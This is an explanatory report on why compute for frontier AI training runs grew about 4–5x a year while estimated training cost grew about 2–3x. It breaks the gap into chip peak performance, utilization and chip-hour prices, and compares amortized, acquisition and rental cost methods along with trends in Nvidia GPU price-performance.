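# Why frontier training costs grew more slowly than training compute

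## What training compute and training cost measure, and how far apart they grew

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed to produce an AI model. Training cost is the cost of the hardware and energy that those operations use up. Over the past decade, training compute for the largest models has grown about four- to fivefold a year, while estimated training cost has grown about two- to threefold a year. A dollar therefore buys more training compute each year.

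### Training runs, chips and FLOP

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, computers feed the network examples, measure its mistakes and adjust the weights to reduce them. Pre-training is the stage that uses the most computation. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The developer then refines the model in post-training and releases it. Using the finished model, which is called inference, also takes computation, but that does not count as training.

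The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), a market Nvidia dominates, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for itself. Their work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication, so a step that multiplies two numbers and adds a third counts as two. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Its peak performance is the highest speed its specification lists for a given number format, meaning how many bits store each number. Nvidia's V100, for instance, peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

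No large run keeps its chips at peak, because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips. Utilization is the share of peak that a run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so 1,000 chips running for a day make 24,000 chip-hours.

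These quantities are enough to estimate a run's compute. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained its 2020 image model ImageGPT for roughly 2,500 V100-days, or 60,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilization, and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

60,000 chip-hours × 3,600 × 125 trillion FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

When a developer has published enough about a model's design and data, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly, because that avoids guessing at utilization. For language models, the rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight for each token of training text, with two used to produce an output and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Many developers publish too little for either method, so individual figures can be rough. Epoch AI allows a factor of 3 either way on its confident estimates and a factor of about 31 on its speculative ones. Its figure for OpenAI's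 GPT-4 is based on secondhand reporting. Such errors have less effect on a growth rate fitted to dozens of models, provided they do not drift in one direction over time.

Compute and cost here both refer to the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers rarely disclose how much they spent on experiments and failed attempts. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as its final run. Excluding the experiments and failed attempts lowers compute and cost by a similar factor, so it should have little effect on the ratio between them.

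### How fast each one grew

A growth factor of 4x a year means that each year's figure is four times the previous year's, so it reaches 16 times the starting point after two years and 64 times after three. This is the same as doubling every six months.

Early estimates of growth in training compute were much higher than today's. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than 11x a year, but their data covered only about 15 models. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used more than 120 models and found a doubling time closer to six months.

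The main source on frontier models is a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI. They define a frontier model as one that was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. From about 2018 to May 2024, training compute for these models grew 4.2x a year (90% confidence interval 3.6x to 4.9x). Epoch AI got 4.17x a year when it refitted the trend to split it into components.

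The 4.2x figure depends on the period and the systems included. Growth was faster before 2018, possibly because early experiments used far less hardware than was available, and a single trend from 2010 onward gives 5.3x. Sevilla and Roldán also excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind game-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3x. A rough check using two OpenAI models suggests a rate between 4x and 5x. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. From there, growth of 4x a year would reach 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5x would reach 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵.

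Training compute has grown somewhat faster for language models alone. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives a rate of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% CI of 4x to 6x. Among the five largest, compute has risen about 10,000-fold over that time. The 5x rate doesn't really conflict with the 4.2x figure, because the intervals overlap and the two figures cover different models and years.

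Training cost has grown more slowly than compute. The main estimate, from Cottier and colleagues, is that cost has grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (90% CI 2.0x to 2.9x). It covers 41 frontier models and counts energy plus the value the hardware lost during each training run. Epoch AI's dashboard now shows faster growth, at 3.5x a year.

### Why chip-hours cancel

Two formulas connect compute with cost:

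Training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Training cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The price per chip-hour can be a market rent, or it can be an owner's hourly cost in lost hardware value and energy. Dividing compute by cost removes the chip-hours:

FLOP per dollar = 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization ÷ price per chip-hour

The 3,600 never changes, so it drops out of the growth factors. What remains is the gap between the growth of compute and the growth of cost:

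Gap = growth in peak FLOP/s × growth in utilization ÷ growth in price per chip-hour

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains one model this year and a larger one next year, using newer chips that cost more per hour.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 1 million | 2 million | 2x |
| Peak performance (FLOP/s) | 100 trillion | 200 trillion | 2x |
| Utilization | 40% | 42% | 1.05x |
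| Price per chip-hour | $2.00 | $2.40 | 1.2x |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.44 × 10²³ | 6.05 × 10²³ | 4.2x |
| Training cost | $2.0 million | $4.8 million | 2.4x |
| FLOP per dollar | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.26 × 10¹⁷ | 1.75x |

The gap is 2 × 1.05 ÷ 1.2 = 1.75x. If the developer had used 10 million chip-hours in the second year instead of 2 million, compute and cost would both have been five times higher, and the gap would still be 1.75x.

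Developers have used many more chips and trained for longer, and together those changes contributed more to compute growth since 2018 than faster chips did. But they raise cost in the same proportion as compute, so they cannot explain why cost grew more slowly. Cost grows more slowly than compute only if peak performance or utilization rises, or the price of a chip-hour falls. Lower-precision arithmetic, for example, raises peak performance because chips run faster on shorter numbers, and Epoch AI counts a 16-bit operation and a 32-bit operation alike as one FLOP.

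The gap between training compute and cost can be wide even when chip prices rise. Nvidia's 2022 H100 cost six times as much as its 2016 P100. But the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

### The size of the gap

Training compute for frontier models grew 4.2x a year while training cost grew 2.4x, so the ratio of compute to cost grew 1.75x a year. Using the 5x annual growth in compute for language models instead gives 2.1x, though this compares the compute of language models with the cost of frontier models of all kinds.

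At a growth rate of 1.75x a year, FLOP per dollar doubles about every 15 months and rises 16-fold in five years. Over the same five years, compute grows about 1,300-fold and cost about 80-fold. A developer that started with a $1 million run would end with an $80 million one. If FLOP per dollar had not improved, the last run would have cost $1.3 billion.

Still, higher spending accounts for about 60% of the growth in compute and cheaper computation for the other 40%, measured on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into sums. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

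The 1.75x is approximate because the identity holds for any single run, while 4.2x and 2.4x are trends through overlapping but different samples. The cost series starts about two years earlier and ends in December 2023. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, their intervals would combine into a 90% range of roughly 1.4x to 2.2x. Adding the two AlphaGo systems back into the compute trend alone would lower the central figure to about 1.4x.

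The models below show how much FLOP per dollar can vary around a trend. Their compute and cost figures come from Epoch AI, with costs in 2023 dollars.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Training cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
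| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

FLOP per dollar rose a little more than sixfold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or about 1.4x a year. Gemini 1.0 Ultra got more FLOP per dollar than Grok 4, though it is older. Google trained it on its own TPUs, which cost Google less than chips from an outside seller. Epoch AI also rounds most of these costs to one significant digit, so comparing any two models gives weak evidence of the underlying rate.

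### Algorithmic progress and the price of using a model

Two other trends also make AI cheaper and are easily confused with the gap. One is algorithmic progress, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores far higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the gain implied by that comparison at 2–5x a year. This gain is not part of the gap, which concerns what the FLOP cost and would be the same if gpt-oss-20b had performed no better than GPT-3.

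Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of 2–6x a year, while the Epoch AI essay gives a guess of about 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This progress multiplies with the growth in FLOP per dollar. If the FLOP needed for a fixed capability fall threefold a year and FLOP per dollar rises 1.75x a year, the cost of training a model to that capability falls a little more than fivefold a year.

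Better software can contribute to either trend. Code that keeps chips busier raises utilization, which widens the gap between compute and cost. A training method or cleaner dataset is algorithmic progress if it reaches the same result with fewer FLOP.

The price of using a finished model is different from the cost of training it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices that providers charged between April 2024 and October 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for the money, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5x to 10x a year. The decline reflects cheaper hardware, competition between providers and algorithmic progress. To isolate the algorithmic part, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline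 of about 3x a year. Of these influences, only cheaper hardware directly helps explain why training costs grew more slowly than training compute. A provider that cuts its margin, for example, lowers the price of an answer without changing what the training run cost.

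## Three ways to count the cost of a training run

Suppose a developer buys a cluster of chips, trains a model on it for three months and then moves the chips to other work. The chips still have most of their value, so the cost of the model depends on how much of their price it has to bear. Acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the hardware. Amortized cost is only the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus energy. Rental cost charges every chip-hour at the market price of renting the chip. As formulas:

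Acquisition cost = number of chips × acquisition cost per chip

Amortized cost = chip-hours × (value lost per chip-hour + energy cost per chip-hour)

Rental cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

The gap of 1.75x a year is based on amortized cost. Rental cost gives a similar gap as long as rents change at the same rate as an owner's hourly cost. Acquisition cost can give a different gap because it doesn't depend on how long the chips run. A six-month run has the same acquisition cost as a three-month run on the same cluster but performs twice as much computation.

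### How the amortized method works

Cottier and colleagues start with the earliest price they can find for a GPU and add the cost of running it in a cluster. Each chip needs a share of a server, which also holds ordinary processors, memory and the links between chips. For three Nvidia GPUs, the P100, V100 and A100, they divided the price of an eight-GPU server by the price of eight GPUs and got 1.54, 1.69 and 1.66. For other chips they use the average, 1.64. The network between servers takes up about 19% of a cluster's cost, which adds a further factor of 1 ÷ 0.81, or 1.23. A GPU with a price of $10,000 therefore has an acquisition cost of:

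$10,000 × 1.64 × 1.23 = about $20,000

The method then depreciates the hardware by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which means dividing its value by 10^0.14, or 1.38, each year. After one year 72% of the value is left, and after two years 52%. Cottier and colleagues took this rate from the growth in GPU performance per dollar for 32-bit arithmetic. If new chips offer 38% more performance per dollar each year, buyers should pay correspondingly less for old ones.

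The training run then bears the value lost while it lasts. With 8,760 hours in a year:

Value lost per chip-hour = value at the start of training × 0.14 × ln 10 ÷ 8,760

The product 0.14 × ln 10 is 0.322. For a chip with an acquisition cost of $20,000, used from new, the result is:

$20,000 × 0.322 ÷ 8,760 = $0.74 per chip-hour, before energy

If the run started two years later, the same chip would cost $0.39 an hour. If the $20,000 covered only the GPU, adding the server and network would roughly double the first figure, to $1.48 an hour.

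The formula is approximate because it applies the starting rate of loss throughout the run, although the loss per hour shrinks as the value falls. For a year-long run, it overestimates the loss as 32% of the starting value instead of 28%, and the error is smaller for shorter runs. Cottier and colleagues accept this error because they can estimate chip-hours more often than they can estimate the number of chips and the length of the run separately.

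To estimate the last component, energy, the method multiplies the server's power rating by 75%, the assumed average draw for GPU servers. It then adds 10% for cooling and power distribution in the data centers of the largest cloud companies, or 25% elsewhere, and multiplies by the industrial electricity price. A server with eight H100s has a power rating of 10.2 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and with the 10% overhead, its energy costs about 8 cents per chip-hour. Energy averages 9% of the amortized cost of the frontier models in the paper, compared with 44% for the chips, 29% for the rest of the server and 17% for the network.

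Depreciation is the hardest of these inputs to observe, but the results are not very sensitive to it. A rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude lowers the estimated costs by 15% on average, and a rate of 0.18 raises them by 10%. Neither significantly changes the growth rate of costs. Faster depreciation leaves the hardware with less value at the start of a run but uses up a larger share of that value during the run, and the two effects partly cancel.

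The length of time chips stay in frontier use gives a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI looked at five chip designs, beginning with the V100, that are no longer used for frontier training. The last frontier model to use each one came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. By that age the formula leaves 28% of the original value, which seems reasonable for a chip that can still do less demanding work. But a constant rate can't capture year-to-year changes in the market, such as the rise in rental prices in 2026.

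### Purchase prices and rents

For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortized cost of $40 million and an acquisition cost of $800 million. A ratio of 20 is about what the formula gives for a three-month run on hardware that has already lost 40% of its value:

$800 million × 0.6 × 0.322 × 0.25 years = $39 million, before energy

The $800 million figure indicates how much capital a developer needed before it could train such a model. The $40 million figure is closer to the cost of the run itself, because the developer could use the cluster for other models afterwards.

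To estimate rental cost, Cottier and colleagues matched each model with a price for its type of chip. They used the price from the cloud provider the developer most likely used, at about the time the developer would have obtained the hardware. They requested some custom quotes and found that actual prices can be well below public ones, so they used the three-year commitment price by default, even though a developer might commit for less time.

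The three methods give almost the same growth rate for cost. The last column shows the 4.2x annual growth in training compute divided by the annual growth in cost.

| Method | Growth in cost per year (90% CI) | Models | Implied gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized | 2.4x (2.0x to 2.9x) | 41 | 1.75x |
| Acquisition | 2.5x (2.1x to 3.0x) | 40 | 1.7x |
| Rental | 2.5x (2.1x to 3.1x) | 36 | 1.7x |

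Rental estimates are about twice as high as amortized ones on average. Cloud providers add a margin, while frontier developers usually own their hardware or negotiate private agreements. A constant factor of two doesn't change the growth rate, so the rental figures support the trend even if they overstate individual costs. The choice of models affects the growth rate more. Amortized cost grew about 3x a year without the models that used TPUs, whose cost Cottier and colleagues had to estimate.

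*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives slightly different figures because it summarizes an earlier version of the paper, which covered 45 models, gave 95% intervals and put the growth of rental cost at 2.6x.

Two developers published enough data to check these estimates against actual spending. BLOOM is a 176-billion-weight language model from BigScience, a research collaboration with a €3 million grant. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, so its proportional share of the grant was about $1.2 million. Cottier and colleagues put its amortized cost at $0.8–0.9 million and its rental cost at $2 million. Meta's training log for OPT-175B lists 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues' rental estimate of $1.5 million was 25% too low, and their amortized estimate of $0.7 million was 65% too low.

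So the amortized method came closer for BLOOM and the rental method for OPT-175B. The BLOOM figure also assumes that spending was proportional to energy use, which may not be true. The comparisons suggest the estimates are the right size, but that amortized cost may be too low. They can't test the growth rate, because both models came out in 2022.

### The effect of longer training runs

A longer training run gets more compute per dollar only if cost is measured as the acquisition cost of the hardware. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, each with an acquisition cost of $20,000, a peak performance of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and 40% utilization. The amortized cost is $0.74 per chip-hour, excluding energy, and the rent is $1.50 per chip-hour, so both grow in proportion to the length of the run, while the acquisition cost stays the same.

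| | 50-day run | 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 12 million | 24 million |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Acquisition cost | $200 million | $200 million |
| Amortized cost | $8.8 million | $17.7 million |
| Rental cost | $18 million | $36 million |
| FLOP per dollar of acquisition cost | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| FLOP per dollar of amortized cost | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ |
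| FLOP per dollar of rental cost | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ |

Doubling the length of a training run from 50 to 100 days doubles the compute per dollar of acquisition cost, even though the chips are no faster or cheaper. Amortized cost does rise, because the chips lose value during the extra 50 days, and so does rental cost, because the renter pays for those days too.

Epoch AI estimates that training time for the five largest language models at any given time has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% CI 1.3x to 1.5x). It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. That share looks high, because 1.4x a year accounts for only about a fifth of 5x annual growth on a logarithmic scale.

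Acquisition cost should therefore have grown more slowly than amortized cost. Cottier and colleagues use a lower estimate of growth in training time, 1.2x a year, and divide 2.4x by it to get an expected growth in acquisition cost of 2.0x a year. That would imply a gap of 2.1x between compute growth and cost growth, or about 2.4x with the 1.4x rate. But acquisition cost grew 2.5x a year in their data, slightly faster than amortized cost. They attribute the discrepancy to the different models in each analysis. The effect of run length follows from the arithmetic, but the available cost trends are too imprecise to show it.

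Runs probably won't keep getting longer at this rate. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) consider a developer that wants as much computation per dollar as possible by a fixed deadline. Starting later gives access to better chips but leaves less time to use them. If performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, the best length is 1/g, because at that length a short delay improves the chips by the same proportion as it shortens the run.

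If hardware improves at a rate of 0.281 a year, the best length for a training run is 3.6 years. Waiting to start also brings better algorithms, and adding their rate of 0.541 cuts the best length to 1.2 years. Adding budget growth, at a rate of 1.03, cuts it to 6.5 months. A developer that can add new chips during the run has less reason to wait for a larger budget, so its runs can last up to about 10 months.

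With newer growth rates, Epoch AI puts the limit on training time at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a limit of one year, which moves the date to around 2029. These limits are economic and depend on forecasts. Slower progress in chips or algorithms would make longer runs worthwhile, while competition to release new models could keep runs shorter.

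The same analysis shows how much compute growth depends on run length. Training compute for the largest language models grew 4.8x a year from 2020. If every run had lasted exactly a year on the hardware it used, the growth would have been 3.2x, though that figure comes from only 19 models and has an interval of 2.3x to 4.3x. Once runs stop getting longer, developers can keep up the old pace only by expanding their computing power faster. Additional chips raise cost under all three methods, so the extra gap between growth in compute and growth in acquisition cost would disappear. The end of lengthening runs would not by itself change the gap between growth in compute and growth in amortized or rental cost.

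### How much of the gap is an assumption

A cost estimate can contain the gap before anyone measures it. The clearest case is Cottier's earlier work, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which covers 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Its main method divides each system's training compute by a figure for FLOP per dollar:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s per dollar of chip price × 35% utilization × two years in seconds

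The two years are the assumed life of a chip. Utilization and chip life are the same for every system, so the conversion from compute to cost changes over time only with GPU performance per dollar. Training compute had grown by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or 5x, and performance per dollar by 0.12, or 1.3x. Cost grew by 0.51 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.2x. Cottier notes that this is one trend subtracted from the other, allowing for rounding and small differences in the data. The gap between compute and cost growth in that analysis is therefore not evidence of what caused it.

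A second method in the same work used the actual prices of the Nvidia GPUs used to train 48 of the systems. It gave costs about twice as high as the first method did, and growth of 2.8x a year. The slower growth came from the smaller sample, since the first method gave the same rate for those 48 systems. The second method also assumed constant utilization and chip life.

The 2024 paper relies less on such assumptions. Cottier and colleagues collected the chip type, number of chips, training time and utilization from developers' publications where they could, and used prices for specific chips. But where a developer did not disclose chip-hours, they could infer them from compute:

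Chip-hours = training compute ÷ (3,600 × peak FLOP/s × assumed utilization)

Multiplying these chip-hours by a price gives the cost. Compute cancels out when it is divided by this cost, so FLOP per dollar for such a model depends only on the chip's specification, its price and the assumed utilization. If the real utilization was 50% but the estimate assumed 35%, the calculated FLOP per dollar does not reflect the higher utilization. The same problem arises when Epoch AI estimates compute from chip-hours, as it did for GPT-4.

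Calculating utilization requires independent figures for compute and chip-hours. Meta's Llama 2 70B is one of the few large models with both. Epoch AI records 1.72 million A100-hours, which at an assumed 40% utilization gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting the operations from the model's size and training text gives 8.4 × 10²³, so actual utilization was about 43%, close to the assumption. Epoch AI's database lists model FLOP utilization, which counts only the operations that contribute to training, for just 63 of its 3,731 models. It lists a training time for 558 and a cost for 225.

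Hardware-based compute estimates also depend on the number format, because peak performance varies with it. When a developer does not report the format, Epoch AI often has to guess, and it typically assumes 32-bit numbers for models from before 2019. A wrong guess can change the estimate several-fold. For MedBERT, a small medical model, uncertainty about the format and the use of specialized circuits could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. If guesses were wrong more often for early models than for later ones, the error would affect the trend.

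Training costs are no easier to estimate for recent models. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour. It based the chip-hours on what is known about Grok 4's predecessor, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up.

The depreciation rate is less of a concern, even though it also comes from a trend in performance per dollar. Cottier and colleagues apply the same rate to every model, so it would create a trend in cost only if developers gradually began using older or newer chips. Testing different dates for buying hardware and starting training did not change the growth rate of cost.

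The gap is therefore partly measured and partly assumed. Chip specifications are public, and most of the GPU prices come from real listings or reports. The contribution of utilization is much less certain, because utilization was an assumed input for many models.

### Errors in the growth rates and missing costs

The compute and cost trends cover different models, and the acquisition figures show how much that can matter. In those figures, a change in the sample turned an expected 2.0x into 2.5x, a difference of 25%. An error of that size in either direction would put the main gap anywhere from 1.4x to 2.2x. The latest rates on Epoch AI's dashboard, 5x for compute and 3.5x for cost, imply a gap of 1.4x. The dashboard gives no start date for the cost trend, so it is unclear whether the two rates cover the same years.

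Cost estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range for amortized cost of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for models that used GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for models that used TPUs. Chip prices and chip-hours contribute most of the uncertainty. Acquisition cost is estimated from fewer inputs, and its range for GPUs is only 0.5 to 2 times the central estimate.

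Estimates of GPT-3's training cost vary more than sixfold depending on the method. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated $0.7 million from the general trend in GPU performance per dollar and $1.1 million from the price of the V100. The 2024 amortized method gives about $2 million. An outside estimate that used on-demand cloud rent was $4.6 million, partly because it assumed $1.50 per chip-hour, compared with $0.52 in the V100-based calculation.

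Errors like these distort the trend mainly if they grow or shrink over time. If the estimates were accurate in 2015 but twice the true cost by the end of 2023, they would overstate growth by a factor of about 1.09 a year. True growth would then be 2.2x a year instead of 2.4x, and the gap 1.9x instead of 1.75x. This could happen if developers got larger discounts as their purchases grew.

All three methods also leave out staff and experiments, which Cottier and colleagues estimated separately for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Including experiments raises GPT-4's amortized hardware cost to $90 million. Research staff, including their equity, made up 29–49% of the total development cost. That share was similar for GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284, so including staff would probably not change the growth rate much.

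The evidence on experiments is weaker. Cottier and colleagues multiply the final run's compute by an uncertain factor, with a median of 2.2, which is the same for all four models. The few available figures vary widely. Training smaller versions of GPT-3 added at least 14% to the main run's compute, while the OPT-175B team put its total cost at about twice that of the largest run. If experiments have taken a growing share of compute, the cost of developing a model has risen faster than the cost of its final run, though total compute would have risen with it.

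Buildings, maintenance, training data and interest on loans are missing too. Including them would lower FLOP per dollar, because they add cost but no training compute. They would change the gap between cost growth and compute growth only if they grew at a different rate from the costs already counted.

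## Chip performance per dollar

A chip's price-performance is its peak FLOP/s in a given number format divided by its purchase price. It covers two of the three terms in the formula for the gap, peak FLOP/s and the price of a chip-hour, but not utilization. Purchase price can stand in for the price of a chip-hour because an owner's hourly cost depends mostly on the price of the hardware.

Performance per dollar grows more slowly than performance per chip when chips also get more expensive, as they did from Nvidia's P100 to its H100 and across its data-center chips in general. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centers from 2007 to 2025. Peak 16-bit performance grew 62% a year and launch prices grew 15%, so performance per dollar grew 41% a year (1.62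 / 1.15 = 1.41). They got the same rate when they fitted a trend directly to performance per dollar for the 68 GPUs with a known price. For the fastest GPU of each year, performance grew 69% a year and price 23%, so performance per dollar grew about 37%.

A growth rate like this means little without the number format. In 2024 Nvidia reported a thousandfold gain in eight years, but it compared the P100's 16-bit speed with the 4-bit speed of its newest chip, the B200. The B200 figure also assumed that half the values in a matrix were zero and the chip could skip them, which doubles its theoretical peak speed. Nvidia has offered this feature since 2020, but *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (2026), by Ibarra, Shan and Nishball of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that almost nobody used it because developers had to prune and retrain their models first. The peak speeds below exclude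 the gain from skipping zeros.

### What made chips faster

| Chip | Year | Peak at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | Gain over previous chip | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 19 | | 16-bit arithmetic in hardware |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 6.6x | First matrix-multiplication units |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 2.5x | Larger matrix-multiplication units |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 3.2x | Larger units, faster data transfer on the chip |
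| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 2.3x | Two pieces of silicon in one package |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 1.0x | Faster 4-bit arithmetic |

The most familiar way to make a chip faster is to add transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimated that the number of transistors in AI chips doubled every 2.9 years, while 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3 years. So designers must also have gotten more work out of each transistor.

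Chips came to deliver more computation per dollar mainly by specializing. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and in 2017 Nvidia added units called Tensor Cores that do only this. Each first-generation Tensor Core could multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third in a single cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The V100, the first GPU to include them, had a peak 16-bit speed more than six times that of the P100, released a year earlier. Later Tensor Cores handled larger matrices. Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second grew only about 20% a year, with further gains from Tensor Cores and shorter number formats.

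Tensor Cores take up chip space that other circuits could use. Nvidia has recently given up some 64-bit performance, which certain scientific simulations need but AI training does not. Among the GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has declined since.

Another way to make a chip faster is to make it bigger. The machines that print chips can't make a die, or single piece of silicon, larger than about 858 square millimeters, and the H100's die was already about 800. For the next generation, Blackwell, Nvidia joined two dies of that size in one package. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, calculated that the Blackwell B200 has only 14% more 16-bit performance per unit of silicon than the H100. The rest of its performance gain came from using twice as much silicon.

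Nvidia also sells Blackwell GPUs as the GB200, which combines them with Nvidia CPUs in liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs. Liquid cooling lets each GPU draw more power, which raises its peak 16-bit performance to 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. That is about 2.5 times the H100's peak for 1.7 times the power (1,200 watts versus 700).

Faster memory keeps the chip from sitting idle while data arrives, though it doesn't raise peak performance. Nvidia has put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its main data-center GPUs since 2016, but memory bandwidth has grown only 23% a year across the lineup, compared with 62% for 16-bit performance. Work that depends on moving data has therefore sped up less than peak performance has.

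### What sets the price

Manufacturing cost is a small part of a chip's price. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 to memory, the largest item, and $1,100 to advanced packaging, which connects the dies and the memory. The dies that do the computing make up less than 15% of the production cost. Most of the rest is for power delivery, assembly and packages that fail.

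The memory figure is simple to reproduce, because a B200 holds 192 gigabytes and Epoch AI assumes a price of about $15 per gigabyte:

192 × $15 = $2,880

The cost of packaging is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates it from the revenue of TSMC, which makes the chips, and assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work. A failed package also wastes the dies and memory inside it. The total excludes research, software and the rest of the server.

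According to Epoch AI, the B200 costs $6,400 to manufacture and has a gross margin of about 80%, which implies a price of about $32,000. Nvidia's overall margin on Blackwell chips is probably lower because it sells most of them inside larger systems.

Because Nvidia's margin is so high, small changes in it affect the B200's price more than changes in the cost of parts do. If memory became 20% more expensive and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the price would rise by $580, or about 2%. If Nvidia cut its margin from 80% to 75%, the price would fall by 20%, to $25,600. A high margin slows the growth of price-performance only while the margin is rising.

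Memory also accounts for a growing share of chip costs. Epoch AI estimates that across AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the share for computing dies stayed at 13–14%. Spending on memory helps chips run real workloads but doesn't raise their peak FLOP/s.

### Long-run estimates

Published growth rates for price-performance vary with the choice of chips and number format.

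| Source | Chips | Years | Format | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.46 years | 1.33x |
| Epoch AI | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.07 years | 1.40x |
| Epoch AI | 57 GPUs with the best price-performance | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.95 years | 1.26x |
| Epoch AI | 33 AI chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 2.1 years | 1.4x |
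| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 2.0 years | 1.41x |

The first three rows come from a 2022 analysis by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu. GPUs used in machine learning improved faster than GPUs in general, but the 95% interval for their doubling time, 1.54 to 3.13 years, easily includes the overall figure of 2.5 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that part of the difference reflected a change in what laboratories bought. If laboratories used mid-range GPUs in 2012 and the best available in 2020, the chips in the sample would improve faster than the technology did. They therefore considered 2.5 years the more reliable estimate.

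Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos estimated in 2023 that chip performance per dollar grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues later used to depreciate hardware. For chips with no clear purchase price, such as Google's TPUs, Hobbhahn and colleagues started from the cloud rental price and assumed that 40% of it was profit.

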